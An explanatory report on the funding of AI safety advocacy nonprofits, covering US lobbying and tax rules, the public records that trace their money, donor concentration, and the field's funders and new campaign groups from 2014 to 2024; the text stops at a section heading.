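# The Funding of AI Safety Advocacy Nonprofits: Size, Donors and Concentration

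## What these organisations are and how their money can be traced

AI safety advocacy nonprofits try to persuade lawmakers, companies and the public to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or systems that escape human control. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, lobbies in Washington on many AI policy issues. The Secure AI Project promotes safety bills in state legislatures. PauseAI US organises local volunteers who press Congress for a treaty against building superhuman AI until somebody knows how to control it.

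These groups depend mainly on donations, and no single register records who gives what. Parts of their funding appear in tax returns, lobbying reports, election filings and the grant lists that some donors publish. Each source covers a different part of the work, so any estimate of the field's size depends on what its compiler counted.

### What counts as advocacy

Advocacy means arguing for a policy and acting to get decision-makers to adopt it. Its narrowest form is direct lobbying, which means asking legislators or their staff to support or oppose particular legislation. Grassroots advocacy organises members of the public to call or meet decision-makers, or to protest at their offices. Public communication, such as films, advertisements and press work, spreads concern about AI and may or may not promote a particular policy. Policy research produces analysis and draft rules, and it counts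 as advocacy only when it is part of an effort to get something adopted, as when a group's staff take a paper to congressional offices rather than just posting it on a university website.

US tax law uses tighter definitions. The Treasury regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, published online in the government's eCFR, defines lobbying for charities that choose a numerical lobbying limit. A communication is direct lobbying only if it reaches a legislator, a legislative employee or an official who helps shape the legislation, and if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is addressed to the general public. It must also refer to specific legislation and reflect a view on it, and it must include a call to action, such as telling readers to contact a legislator or giving them a phone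 number or a petition.

The legal definition of lobbying excludes much of what an ordinary person would call lobbying. In one of the regulation's examples, a newsletter praises a pending bill and recommends its passage, but this isn't grassroots lobbying because the newsletter doesn't encourage readers to do anything about the bill. In another, a pamphlet gives readers a coupon to send to their legislators in support of a "drug-free America". That isn't lobbying either, because the slogan doesn't refer to a particular bill. A petition to Congress for "safe AI" would probably be excluded for the same reason. The definition also excludes a letter to an agency about the rules it is drafting.

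Research can also count as lobbying because of how a group later uses it. Suppose a group sends 50 people a partisan report on a bill and, two months later, mails it to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to write to their senators. Under the eCFR, both the letter and the report are grassroots lobbying unless there is evidence of another purpose. Whatever the group paid for the report in the six months before the mailing counts too.

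An invented budget shows how much hangs on this. Take a group that spends $5 million a year:

- $300,000 on staff who ask legislators to vote for particular bills
- $100,000 on emails asking supporters to call Congress about those bills
- $1.1 million on videos and press work in support of the same policies
- $1.5 million on policy staff who draft proposals and brief officials
- $2 million on academic research with no campaign behind it

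The organisation spends $300,000 on direct lobbying, $400,000 on lobbying as defined for tax purposes, and $3 million on advocacy. Its whole budget is $5 million, which is the figure that would be counted in a total of the budgets of "AI policy organisations". All four figures are defensible, and the largest is almost seventeen times the smallest.

### The legal forms

Most American groups choose between two sections of the tax code, and some set up an organisation under each. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but its political activity is limited. Donors to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, don't get this deduction, but the organisation may lobby as much as it likes. *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment of Political Campaign...* (2022), by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, explains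 that more generous tax benefits generally come with stricter limits.

| Legal form | Lobbying | Election campaigns | Deductible gifts | Donors' names public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Limited | Forbidden | Yes | No |
| Private foundation, 501(c)(3) | Subject to tax from the first dollar | Forbidden | Yes, on less generous terms | Yes |
| Social welfare organisation, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, but not as the primary activity | No | No |
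| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited, independently of candidates | No | Yes, for the immediate donor |

The ban on campaigning by charities is absolute, but a 501(c)(4) may campaign as long as social welfare remains its primary activity. No rule sets a numerical threshold for "primary", and the Joint Committee on Taxation notes that a group might spend up to half its money on clear campaign work and still claim that social welfare is its main business. A 501(c)(4) reports the size of its large gifts to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, but since a rule change in 2020 it no longer has to report the donors' names. A public charity must still give the IRS the names of its large donors, though the public doesn't see them.

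A super PAC is a political committee that raises and spends unlimited sums to elect or defeat candidates. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law, says in *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* that these committees may take money from individuals, companies, unions and other political committees, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors. A super PAC may not give to candidates and is supposed to act independently of them, but the rules now allow some coordination. The Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) criticises an FEC decision that lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing.

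Super PACs must name their donors, but the original source of the money may stay hidden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the 501(c)(4) as the donor. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, the AI news site Transformer traced at least $5.5 million that passed through one AI safety group this way.

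### How much a charity may lobby

By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities, but the court decisions collected by the Joint Committee on Taxation don't set an exact threshold. One court found that less than 5% of an organisation's activities was not substantial, another found that roughly 16 to 20% of spending was substantial, and a third rejected percentages altogether. A charity that exceeds the limit can lose its exemption, and the IRS may also tax its lobbying spending for that year at 5%.

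Since 1976 most public charities have been able to elect a dollar limit on their lobbying spending instead, set on a sliding scale under section 501(h). For a charity that spends $5 million a year on its charitable purposes, the limit is calculated as follows.

| Slice of spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
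| Remaining $3,500,000 | 5% | $175,000 |
| **Total: $5,000,000** | | **$400,000** |

The table in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the same $400,000 more directly, as $225,000 plus 5% of everything above $1.5 million, which adds $175,000. Of that $400,000, at most a quarter ($100,000) may go to grassroots lobbying, but the charity could spend the whole amount on direct lobbying. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, by legislative attorney Justin Chung (2025), sets out a separate scale for grassroots lobbying, from 5% of the first $500,000 down to 1.25% of the last portion, which also comes to $100,000.

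A charity that exceeds the limit owes tax on the excess but can keep its exemption. If the charity spent $500,000 on lobbying, it would owe 25% of the $100,000 excess, or $25,000. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying normally exceeded 150% of the allowance, which the IRS generally judges over four years. With a steady $5 million budget, that means spending more than $2.4 million on lobbying over the four years.

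Small charities may spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying than large ones. A charity that spends $5 million may devote 8% of it to lobbying. The allowance reaches its $1 million cap at $17 million of spending, so a charity that spends $50 million may devote 2%. Congress set these amounts in 1976 and did not index them to inflation.

Few charities make the election, though; Chung cites an estimate of under 2% of those eligible. Charities that make the election count lobbying differently from those that don't. A charity without the election must weigh all its activities, including volunteers' time, and an appeal to the public on general policy can count as lobbying even if it names no bill. The same leaflet could therefore count as lobbying by one charity but not by another, so the lobbying figures on their tax returns aren't strictly comparable.

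### Why foundations and donor-advised funds hold back

A private foundation is a charity funded by one or a few sources, typically a person, a family or a company. It can owe a penalty tax on any amount it spends on lobbying, including grants it earmarks for that purpose.

Foundation money can still lawfully pay for lobbying in two ways. The simpler is a general support grant. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation owes no tax if a charity later uses part of an unearmarked grant to influence legislation. The other is a grant for a project that includes some lobbying. The IRS's *Specific project grants* allows this as long as the foundation's grants to the project for the year don't exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. If a project costs $1 million and $200,000 of that is for lobbying, one foundation may give up to $800,000.

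The Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* points out that the foundation doesn't need to forbid lobbying in either case. Many forbid it anyway. Its *Project Grant Rule* (2023) attributes this to worry that a project grant might look earmarked for lobbying, and adds that the prohibition makes the grantee's work harder. So part of the shortage of foundation money for lobbying comes from caution rather than the law.

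A private foundation that gives to a 501(c)(4), or to anything else that isn't a public charity, must generally exercise "expenditure responsibility". This involves inquiries before the grant, then reports and records to prove that the money went to charitable purposes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *IRS and Treasury Release 2025-2026 Guidance Plan*. The grant agreement must also prohibit lobbying, according to the law firm Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying Overview for Private Foundations*. A foundation can therefore pay a 501(c)(4) to educate the public but not to lobby, even though its founders probably chose that legal form in order to lobby.

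Donor-advised funds also make money hard to trace, but in a different way. A donor puts money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which organisations should receive grants. The sponsor makes the final decision but nearly always follows the recommendation. Sponsors controlled more than $327 billion in these accounts in 2024, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica.

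Very little of that money can go directly to a lobbying group. The Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds* explains that gifts from these accounts to a 501(c)(4) need special oversight, while gifts to ordinary public charities do not. Some sponsors do not allow gifts to 501(c)(4)s at all. Vanguard Charitable's written policy restricts grants to 501(c)(3) organisations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fidelity and Schwab Ban Gifts From Donor-Advised Funds to NRA-Affiliated Charities*. In November 2023 the Treasury proposed regulations that would go further and ban the use of the accounts for lobbying and campaigns, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Proposed IRS Regulations of Donor-Advised Funds Fall Short, Critics Say*. The Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule* still listed the regulations as a proposal in May 2026.

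Donor-advised funds give heavily to charities that lobby within their legal limits. Flannery and Mittendorf (2025), in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*, examined electronic tax returns from 2020 to 2022. They counted a charity as politically engaged if it spent more than 1% of its budget on lobbying, had an affiliate active in campaigns, or reported campaign activity of its own. Sponsors of donor-advised funds gave to such charities at 1.7 times the rate of other sources.

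The natural donors to a 501(c)(4) that wants to lobby are therefore individuals and companies that can do without a charitable deduction. For a donor who saves 35 cents of tax on each deducted dollar, a $1 million gift costs $650,000 if it goes to a charity and the full $1 million if it goes to a 501(c)(4).

### The records and their faults

The best single source is Form 990, the annual public return of a US nonprofit. It gives revenue, spending, assets and top salaries, and a schedule to the form covers lobbying and campaign work. The return is due four and a half months after the financial year ends, and an extension adds six more. A group whose financial year is the calendar year can therefore file its 2025 figures as late as mid-November 2026, after that month's elections. Groups that normally take in $50,000 or less need only send a short notice without accounts, so the form provides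 no financial data on most of the smallest campaigns.

Form 990 is also a poor guide to when money became available. Accounting rules generally require a nonprofit to record an unconditional promise as revenue, in full, in the year the donor makes it. If a foundation promises $6 million over three years and pays it as $4 million, $1 million and $1 million, the recipient's revenue rises by $6 million in the first year and then falls sharply. For the project-grant rule, the IRS lets the foundation count either the actual payments or $2 million in each year. Comparing groups by a single year's revenue can make the timing of a promise look like growth or decline, so spending is usually a steadier guide to size.

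Lobbying reports appear sooner. Organisations that lobby the federal government above certain thresholds file them every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The reports leave out appeals to the public, and they name the bills without dividing the money among them. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Who Is Lobbying Against Charity Reform* (2024) therefore estimates the spending on one charity reform bill, the ACE Act, by assuming that each organisation spread its money evenly over all the bills it listed. On that assumption, about $3.01 million of the $4.73 million that thirteen organisations spent on lobbying went to the ACE Act. The assumption may be the best available, but it is still a guess. Lobbying on AI is easier to isolate in the reports of an AI safety group than in those of a business association, since most of the group's lobbying concerns AI.

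Election filings give names and dates, which makes them the most exact of the records for what they cover. FEC rules also require groups that aren't political committees to report independent election spending once it passes $250 for a given election in a calendar year. The filings don't cover a group's ordinary work between elections.

Private foundations must list their grants and major donors on their tax returns, and some large funders keep public databases that show grants well before the tax filings do. Individual donors don't have to publish anything. Funders may also leave some grants out of their databases, especially politically sensitive ones, so totals from these databases probably understate the share of funding that goes to advocacy.

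Regranting, in which one donor's money passes through a second grantmaker, can instead inflate totals. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund and the fund passes $9 million on to campaign groups, counting both grants gives a total of $19 million. The same double counting happens on a smaller scale when a charity makes a grant to its own 501(c)(4) affiliate. Donor-advised funds are a worse problem for tracing money because they hide the link between donor and recipient. A foundation that gives through one needs to list only the fund's sponsor as its grantee, and the sponsor reports its grants in aggregate, without matching them to accounts. Flannery and Mittendorf found that sponsors with more foundation money also gave more to politically engaged charities. This is consistent with some foundations using the accounts for secrecy, but a correlation among sponsors can't establish what any one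 donor intended.

Gifts in cryptocurrency raise a different problem because their value is hard to establish. A charity records tokens at their market value on the day it receives them. If they are worth $10 million that day and the charity later sells them for $6 million, its books show a $10 million gift and a $4 million loss, and people will then cite both $10 million and $6 million as the size of the gift. If the token is thinly traded, the charity may never have been able to sell at the quoted price.

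British groups publish less about their finances. Private companies must file accounts within nine months of the end of their financial year, and registered charities must file within ten. Small companies may file a balance sheet without a statement of income or spending. The balance sheet shows whether reserves rose or fell but not how much the group raised, and the accounts need not name the donors.

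### Measuring concentration

A total says nothing about how many people stand behind it. The usual summary is a concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and also use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. Take each donor's share of the money, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ is the first donor's share, s₂ the second's, and so on for all n donors. Suppose a group raises $10 million from two donors, one of whom gives $8 million and the other $2 million. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the index is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Had each given $5 million it would be 0.5, the lowest value that two donors can produce. A single donor gives 1, and thousands of small donors bring it close to 0. Dividing 1 by the index gives an equivalent number of equal donors, here about 1.5, which is perhaps the more intuitive way to say that the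 second donor doesn't add much independence.

Because the index squares each donor's share, missing small gifts barely changes it, but missing a large one can change it a great deal. Suppose public records identify one donor as the source of $6 million of a group's $10 million, and the source of the rest is unknown. The index is about 0.36 if the other $4 million came from thousands of small donors, 0.52 if it came from one other person, and 1 if it came from the same donor through a donor-advised fund.

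## 2014 to 2022: money for research, little for campaigning

In 2014, two small institutes did almost all the work called AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, did mathematical research on making superhuman AI safe. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford, studied the big questions about humanity's future. Together they spent $1.75 million that year. By 2022, donors were giving the field tens of millions of dollars at a time, but hardly any of that money went to lobbying or campaigning.

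### What the early totals counted

The $1.75 million figure comes from Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), published by the Center for Effective Altruism. The centre promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk of human extinction or similar catastrophe from superhuman AI. He tried to count money in the year the work happened, so he spread a round of research grants awarded in 2015 over 2016, 2017 and later. For companies, he estimated how much of their time researchers spent on safety and counted $300,000 a year for each full-time post. At that rate, the three or four safety researchers at Google DeepMind at the end of 2016 would cost about $1 million a year.

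He left out people working on near-term AI policy, and computer scientists whose work might help with safety but was done for other reasons. His 2017 figure of $10.5 million was a forecast, which he called a very loose guess, and it excluded at least one planned research centre and the next round of grants. Later posts often misquote his 2017 total as about $9 million.

The figure of about $40 million for 2019 comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). The careers charity averaged grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder, over 2017 to 2019 because Open Philanthropy often paid for several years at once. It guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to long-term causes and to building the effective altruism movement, and used its impressions to estimate how much of that went to AI. It counted only donors who gave in the name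 of effective altruism, so the figure excludes company spending. 80,000 Hours warned that all its figures were extremely rough.

| Year | Estimated total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by safety organisations |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same, with some company researchers |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, as a forecast |
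| 2019 | $40 million | Gifts by effective altruist donors, without companies |

The last two rows can't be used to calculate a growth rate, since one estimates spending and the other mostly grants. A single grant could also account for much of the later figure. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which would add $10 million a year to the three-year average, or a quarter of the total, if 80,000 Hours counted it in full. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord instead gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for spending on AI risk in 2020, which probably better reflects how uncertain these estimates were.

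### The first large donors

Elon Musk made the first gift that was large by these standards. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then a volunteer-run group in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and Musk gave FLI $10 million for a grants programme. In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said he gave the money because these researchers thought safety was important and he agreed with them. Most of it was for technical research and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and policy, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised.

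Nearly 300 teams applied to the first round. Musk's contribution was capped at $6 million, paid in equal parts over three years, and Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million after deciding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the 37 winning projects, which included work on how AI systems could learn what people want, a study of human control over autonomous weapons, and a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for research on AI policy. The two contributions give the round a concentration index of 0.72, equivalent to about 1.4 donors giving equal amounts.

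Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, soon became the field's main funder. Its money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority in 2016. He explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the funder was shorter of staff time than of money, and that he saw few projects ready for a grant. He expected to have to help build the organisations he wanted to fund.

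The grants still grew quickly. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* called it the funder's biggest grant in the field at that point. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and $3.75 million to MIRI, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. In 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that studies AI and national security for policymakers.

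Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had been supporting the field for longer. He was a major donor to MIRI and helped found both FLI and the Cambridge centre. In 2017 he paid for a grants programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gets most of its money from him, began making grants in 2019. It gave applicants a second large source of money, though Tallinn's fortune was much smaller than Moskovitz's.

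### How much of it was advocacy

Neither estimate of the total gives a separate figure for advocacy, and the grants only partly show how much it received. The Open Philanthropy grants named so far come to about $95 million, of which $55 million went to CSET. The list leaves out many smaller grants, so this isn't the true split of its giving, but it shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund policy work, in this case analysis. CSET's researchers advised officials, which can shape policy, but the centre wasn't set up to campaign for particular bills.

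Farquhar's figures for the earlier years show less support for policy. Budgets for AI strategy, his term for non-technical work on how to handle AI, grew by about 20% in 2016, while the total doubled. Projects devoted to outreach remained small, although MIRI and FHI did some outreach alongside their research.

FLI was the closest to an advocacy group among the early grantees. For 2016, it wanted about $150,000 for two communications staff to write and collect news about catastrophic risks. The only real campaign in its plans was unrelated to AI. FLI planned to spend $100,000, including $45,000 for student organisers, to get universities and cities to stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons.

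Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 towards the institute's general costs that year, although its staff doubted that FLI's articles would improve press coverage and thought divestment had only a weak link to nuclear policy. They saw some value in a small win that might prepare the institute for larger advocacy later. Open Philanthropy later made further general support grants of $100,000 to $250,000 each, and then gave $176,000 for educational materials on AI risk. The grants total $726,000, which is less than 1% of the $95 million, and not all of it should count as advocacy.

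### Why donors avoided campaigns

Open Philanthropy, the main funder, deliberately put little money into campaigning and published its reasons. Its 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that nobody yet understood the risks or the policy options well, and that "advocating for regulation would be premature". A year later Karnofsky explained how early regulation could do harm. He thought the AI systems of the time posed few risks and did a lot of good, so rules might slow useful work or drive research underground or abroad. Rules based on a poor understanding of the problem might also be the wrong ones.

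He was just as worried about publicity. He thought attempts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to crude press coverage, and that more of it could lead to bad regulation. AI researchers who opposed that regulation might then turn against any discussion of risk. The field badly needed those researchers, since few people with machine learning expertise were working on safety. The polarisation he feared was between researchers and the people who worried about AI, rather than between political parties. He added that people who took grants to talk about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible.

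A related fear was that publicity could spread dangerous ideas. Open Philanthropy noted in its report that if one country expected a rival to make a military leap with AI, the expectation alone could upset nuclear deterrence. A donor who believed this had some reason not to publicize how powerful the technology might become, though the report did not draw that conclusion.

Open Philanthropy answered part of its own case. It argued that governments might regulate AI whatever donors did, that careful thought beforehand would improve the rules, and that visible safety work by computer scientists might reduce the perceived need for regulation. Karnofsky wrote that the attention AI had received already made premature regulation a risk. He wanted institutions that could publish credible analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if they concluded that governments should not do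 so for the foreseeable future. CSET roughly fit that description. These replies justify funding analysis, but not paying anyone to promote a rule once the analysis supports it.

Farquhar was more willing to question the caution. He said organisations were "stepping carefully" because they feared framing the issue badly, so there was little focused outreach. He suggested that it might be useful for someone to fill the gap within a year or two. He also warned that slow growth in non-technical funding could leave policymakers without guidance on long-run strategy.

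The disagreement is mainly about timing. Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would arrive within 20 years, and he argued that philanthropy works best when it builds fields slowly, before anyone needs them. Advocacy groups also take years to hire good people and earn legislators' trust. So there was a case, by his own reasoning, for starting some early, even without a bill to support. His judgement that there was no good bill in 2016 is harder to fault. Early groups would have had to keep donors and staff interested while asking for very little, and some might have asked for bad laws just to have something to do.

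### Buterin's gift

In 2021 FLI received a gift far larger than any the field had seen. It originated in dog-themed cryptocurrencies sent to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The anonymous founder of one of them, Shiba Inu, said that he had given Buterin half of all the coins in August 2020. Developers of similar coins also sent Buterin tokens, hoping that his well-known account would attract buyers. Prices then rose sharply, and at one point Buterin's holdings were worth over $1 billion on paper.

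Buterin gave much of this away, half to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid-19 crisis, and half to FLI. Nobody knew how much the coins would sell for. Fortune (2021) reported doubts about how much of CryptoRelief's half could be turned into medical supplies. Buterin expected at most $10 million to $25 million in cash, because he thought the market was too thin to absorb more.

FLI's share is usually put at about $665 million, which is best read as the value of the coins when the institute received them. Buterin remembers a smaller amount of cash, saying that "they managed to cash out something like $500M". Accounts differ on who "they" were. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026), a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's site, attributes the $500 million to both charities together, while another MEXC item quotes the remark without making this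 clear. If FLI raised $500 million alone, it realised about three quarters of the $665 million. If the two charities split the $500 million equally, FLI got about $250 million, which is still six times the 80,000 Hours estimate for the whole field in 2019.

The institute used some of the money to support research, including fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who work on AI's risks to human survival. It kept much of the rest in reserve. Before the gift, the institute had been raising $100,000 at a time from a funder with doubts about its public work. Now it could decide how much of that work to do.

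FLI later moved towards policy advocacy, and in 2026, five years after his donation, Buterin publicly distanced himself from the change. He warned that aggressive campaigns on AI policy could provoke a backlash, and said he preferred work on cybersecurity and pandemic detection. Karnofsky had raised a similar worry ten years before.

MIRI also benefited from the same boom. In 2021 it received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Buterin. Buterin had thus funded both MIRI, which was still doing research at the time, and a group that would later campaign.

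### The FTX Future Fund

FTX exchange founder Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, also with money from cryptocurrency. The fund said it aimed to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it reported about $130 million in grants and investments across all its causes.

About $32 million of its announced grants between February and August were for AI safety. That is 80% of what 80,000 Hours had estimated for the entire field three years before, though some of these grants may never have been paid in full. The grants followed the established pattern. The nonprofit Ought got $5 million to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and a mathematician at Cornell got $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A training programme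 for students received $490,000, and a survey on when AI would outperform humans received $250,000.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed the same month. Grantees lost the payments it had promised them. They also risked losing money it had already paid, because bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to recover some of what it paid out before the collapse. Groups that had received money after 11 August, in the three months before the filing, were especially at risk, and many had to give it back. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, eventually agreed to repay about $27 million, which was everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

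A group that had hired staff because it was promised a grant had to look for a new donor while setting aside money it might owe the old one. Groups seeking large grants usually had to apply to Open Philanthropy or Tallinn's fund.

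## 2023 and 2024: the first groups founded to campaign and lobby

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX, one of the largest donors to AI safety, filed for bankruptcy. Public interest in AI then rose sharply. Over the next two years, activists founded at least six groups to campaign or lobby on AI risk, and some older organisations took up the same work.

### Two public statements

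In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no major company stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

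Neither organisation seems to have published what its statement cost. An open letter mainly takes staff time to collect and check signatures, so the direct cost was probably small next to FLI's reserves. Open Philanthropy gave CAIS $4.0 million in April 2023, according to Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated in 2025). That grant was for general support, so it is little help in estimating what the statement cost.

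The statements weakened the old case for keeping quiet. Karnofsky had feared in 2016 that publicity would turn AI researchers against any discussion of risk, but some of the most famous researchers were now leading it. He had also seen no good regulation to promote, but by mid-2023 governments were working on rules anyway. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and Britain had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce.

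Business lobbyists were also paying more attention to AI. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, up from fewer than 160 in 2022, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*.

The one-sentence statement didn't name a policy, which is partly why the heads of rival companies could sign it. After an open letter was published, someone still had to decide which policies to ask for and keep lobbying for them as bills moved through committee.

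### Who founded what

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in spring 2023 to campaign for the pause that the March letter had demanded. The group began as a network of volunteers with very little money, and held its first protest that May outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its American branch, led by Holly Elmore, later became a separate charity.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit company, appeared in autumn 2023, around the time of the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, had worked on policy at Conjecture, a London AI safety company backed by venture capital. ControlAI's early campaigns opposed a proposal to exempt the most general AI models from parts of the EU's AI Act, and called for a ban on deepfakes.

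Daniel Colson launched the AI Policy Institute in August 2023 to poll Americans about AI and report the results to politicians. In its first survey, 72% of respondents wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Polling is a cheap form of advocacy because every lobbyist in the field can quote the same survey. However, a pollster with a cause also chooses the questions, which can bias the results.

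CAIS set up a lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as a 501(c)(4). InfluenceWatch, a website critical of many advocacy groups, reports that the IRS recognised this status in a letter dated September 2023 and that the fund had not filed a tax return by June 2024. By then the fund was sponsoring a major bill in California, so voters and legislators had no public accounts for one of the bill's main backers. Nothing about this was improper, but tax returns arrive too late to be of much use while a bill is being debated.

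Americans for Responsible Innovation, also a 501(c)(4), was working in Washington by early 2024. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads the group, which works on many issues besides extinction risk. The Center for AI Policy, another Washington lobbying group, founded in 2023, ran short of money and closed in 2025.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, then called Encode Justice, in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. She was at school in California and wanted to oppose a ballot measure that would have used algorithms to help decide which defendants to release before trial. Encode's members later took up catastrophic risks as well as bias and surveillance. By 2024 it described itself as a movement of a thousand young people across every inhabited continent.

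Little is publicly known about how much most of these groups spent in their first year or who funded them. Most of the available figures come from donors who publish their grants, so those donors may look more important than they were.

MIRI moved from research towards advocacy without founding a new group. In March 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a six-month pause wasn't enough and that governments should shut down the training of the most powerful systems indefinitely. In January 2024 the institute announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research, because it thought research on making superhuman AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time. Few grantmakers would have paid for such an abrupt change, but MIRI's cryptocurrency gifts from 2021 allowed it to make the change before looking for new donors.

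### A thin market for grants

Five new grantmaking programmes opened in 2023. Four of them, Lightspeed Grants, Manifund's regranting programme, an AI safety fund at the Foresight Institute and the donors' circle Meta Charity Funders, together committed between $8.5 million and $9.7 million, some of it for causes other than AI safety. That total is less than a third of the $32 million in AI safety grants that the FTX Future Fund had announced in seven months of 2022. The fifth programme, the Nonlinear Network, let applicants approach many funders at once.

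Not all of this money was new. Jaan Tallinn was the main funder of the first Lightspeed round, which aimed to give away $5 million and drew about 600 applications, a little over $8,000 for each application.

McAleese estimates that in 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, Tallinn's fund, SFF, spent $30 million (including Lightspeed), and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, spent $4.3 million. Those amounts give a concentration index of 0.47, equivalent to about two equal donors. The true index was probably higher, because the Long-Term Future Fund itself received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year. McAleese was mainly counting research, so his totals are weak evidence of how much was available for campaigns. He lists a $250,000 SFF grant to the Campaign for Responsible AI, but most of his examples are research organisations.

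Applicants also had trouble getting a decision. In September 2023 Open Philanthropy had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, and all its AI teams were short of staff. The Long-Term Future Fund said it could use another $450,000 a month. A new campaign group had no track record and an unfamiliar plan, so a grantmaker had to spend scarce time judging whether it might do more harm than good.

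Groups that wanted to lobby without limit had even fewer potential funders. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came through Good Ventures, a foundation, and the tax rules on foundations made grants to a 501(c)(4) difficult and grants for lobbying costly. But Open Philanthropy also had its own 501(c)(4), the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which could have supported lobbying groups on a large scale if its leaders and donors had wanted to.

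Tallinn was the more obvious donor. He could give as an individual, and in 2023 he made AI governance a priority. In its 2024 round, SFF gave $1.6 million to the CAIS Action Fund and $1.1 million to CAIS itself, when Open Philanthropy was funding neither. SFF had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million in that round and gave more than $19 million, but funding gaps remained. Because Tallinn is Estonian, he could fund a group's lobbying of Congress but not its efforts to elect sympathetic candidates.

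### Open Philanthropy's fellows in Congress

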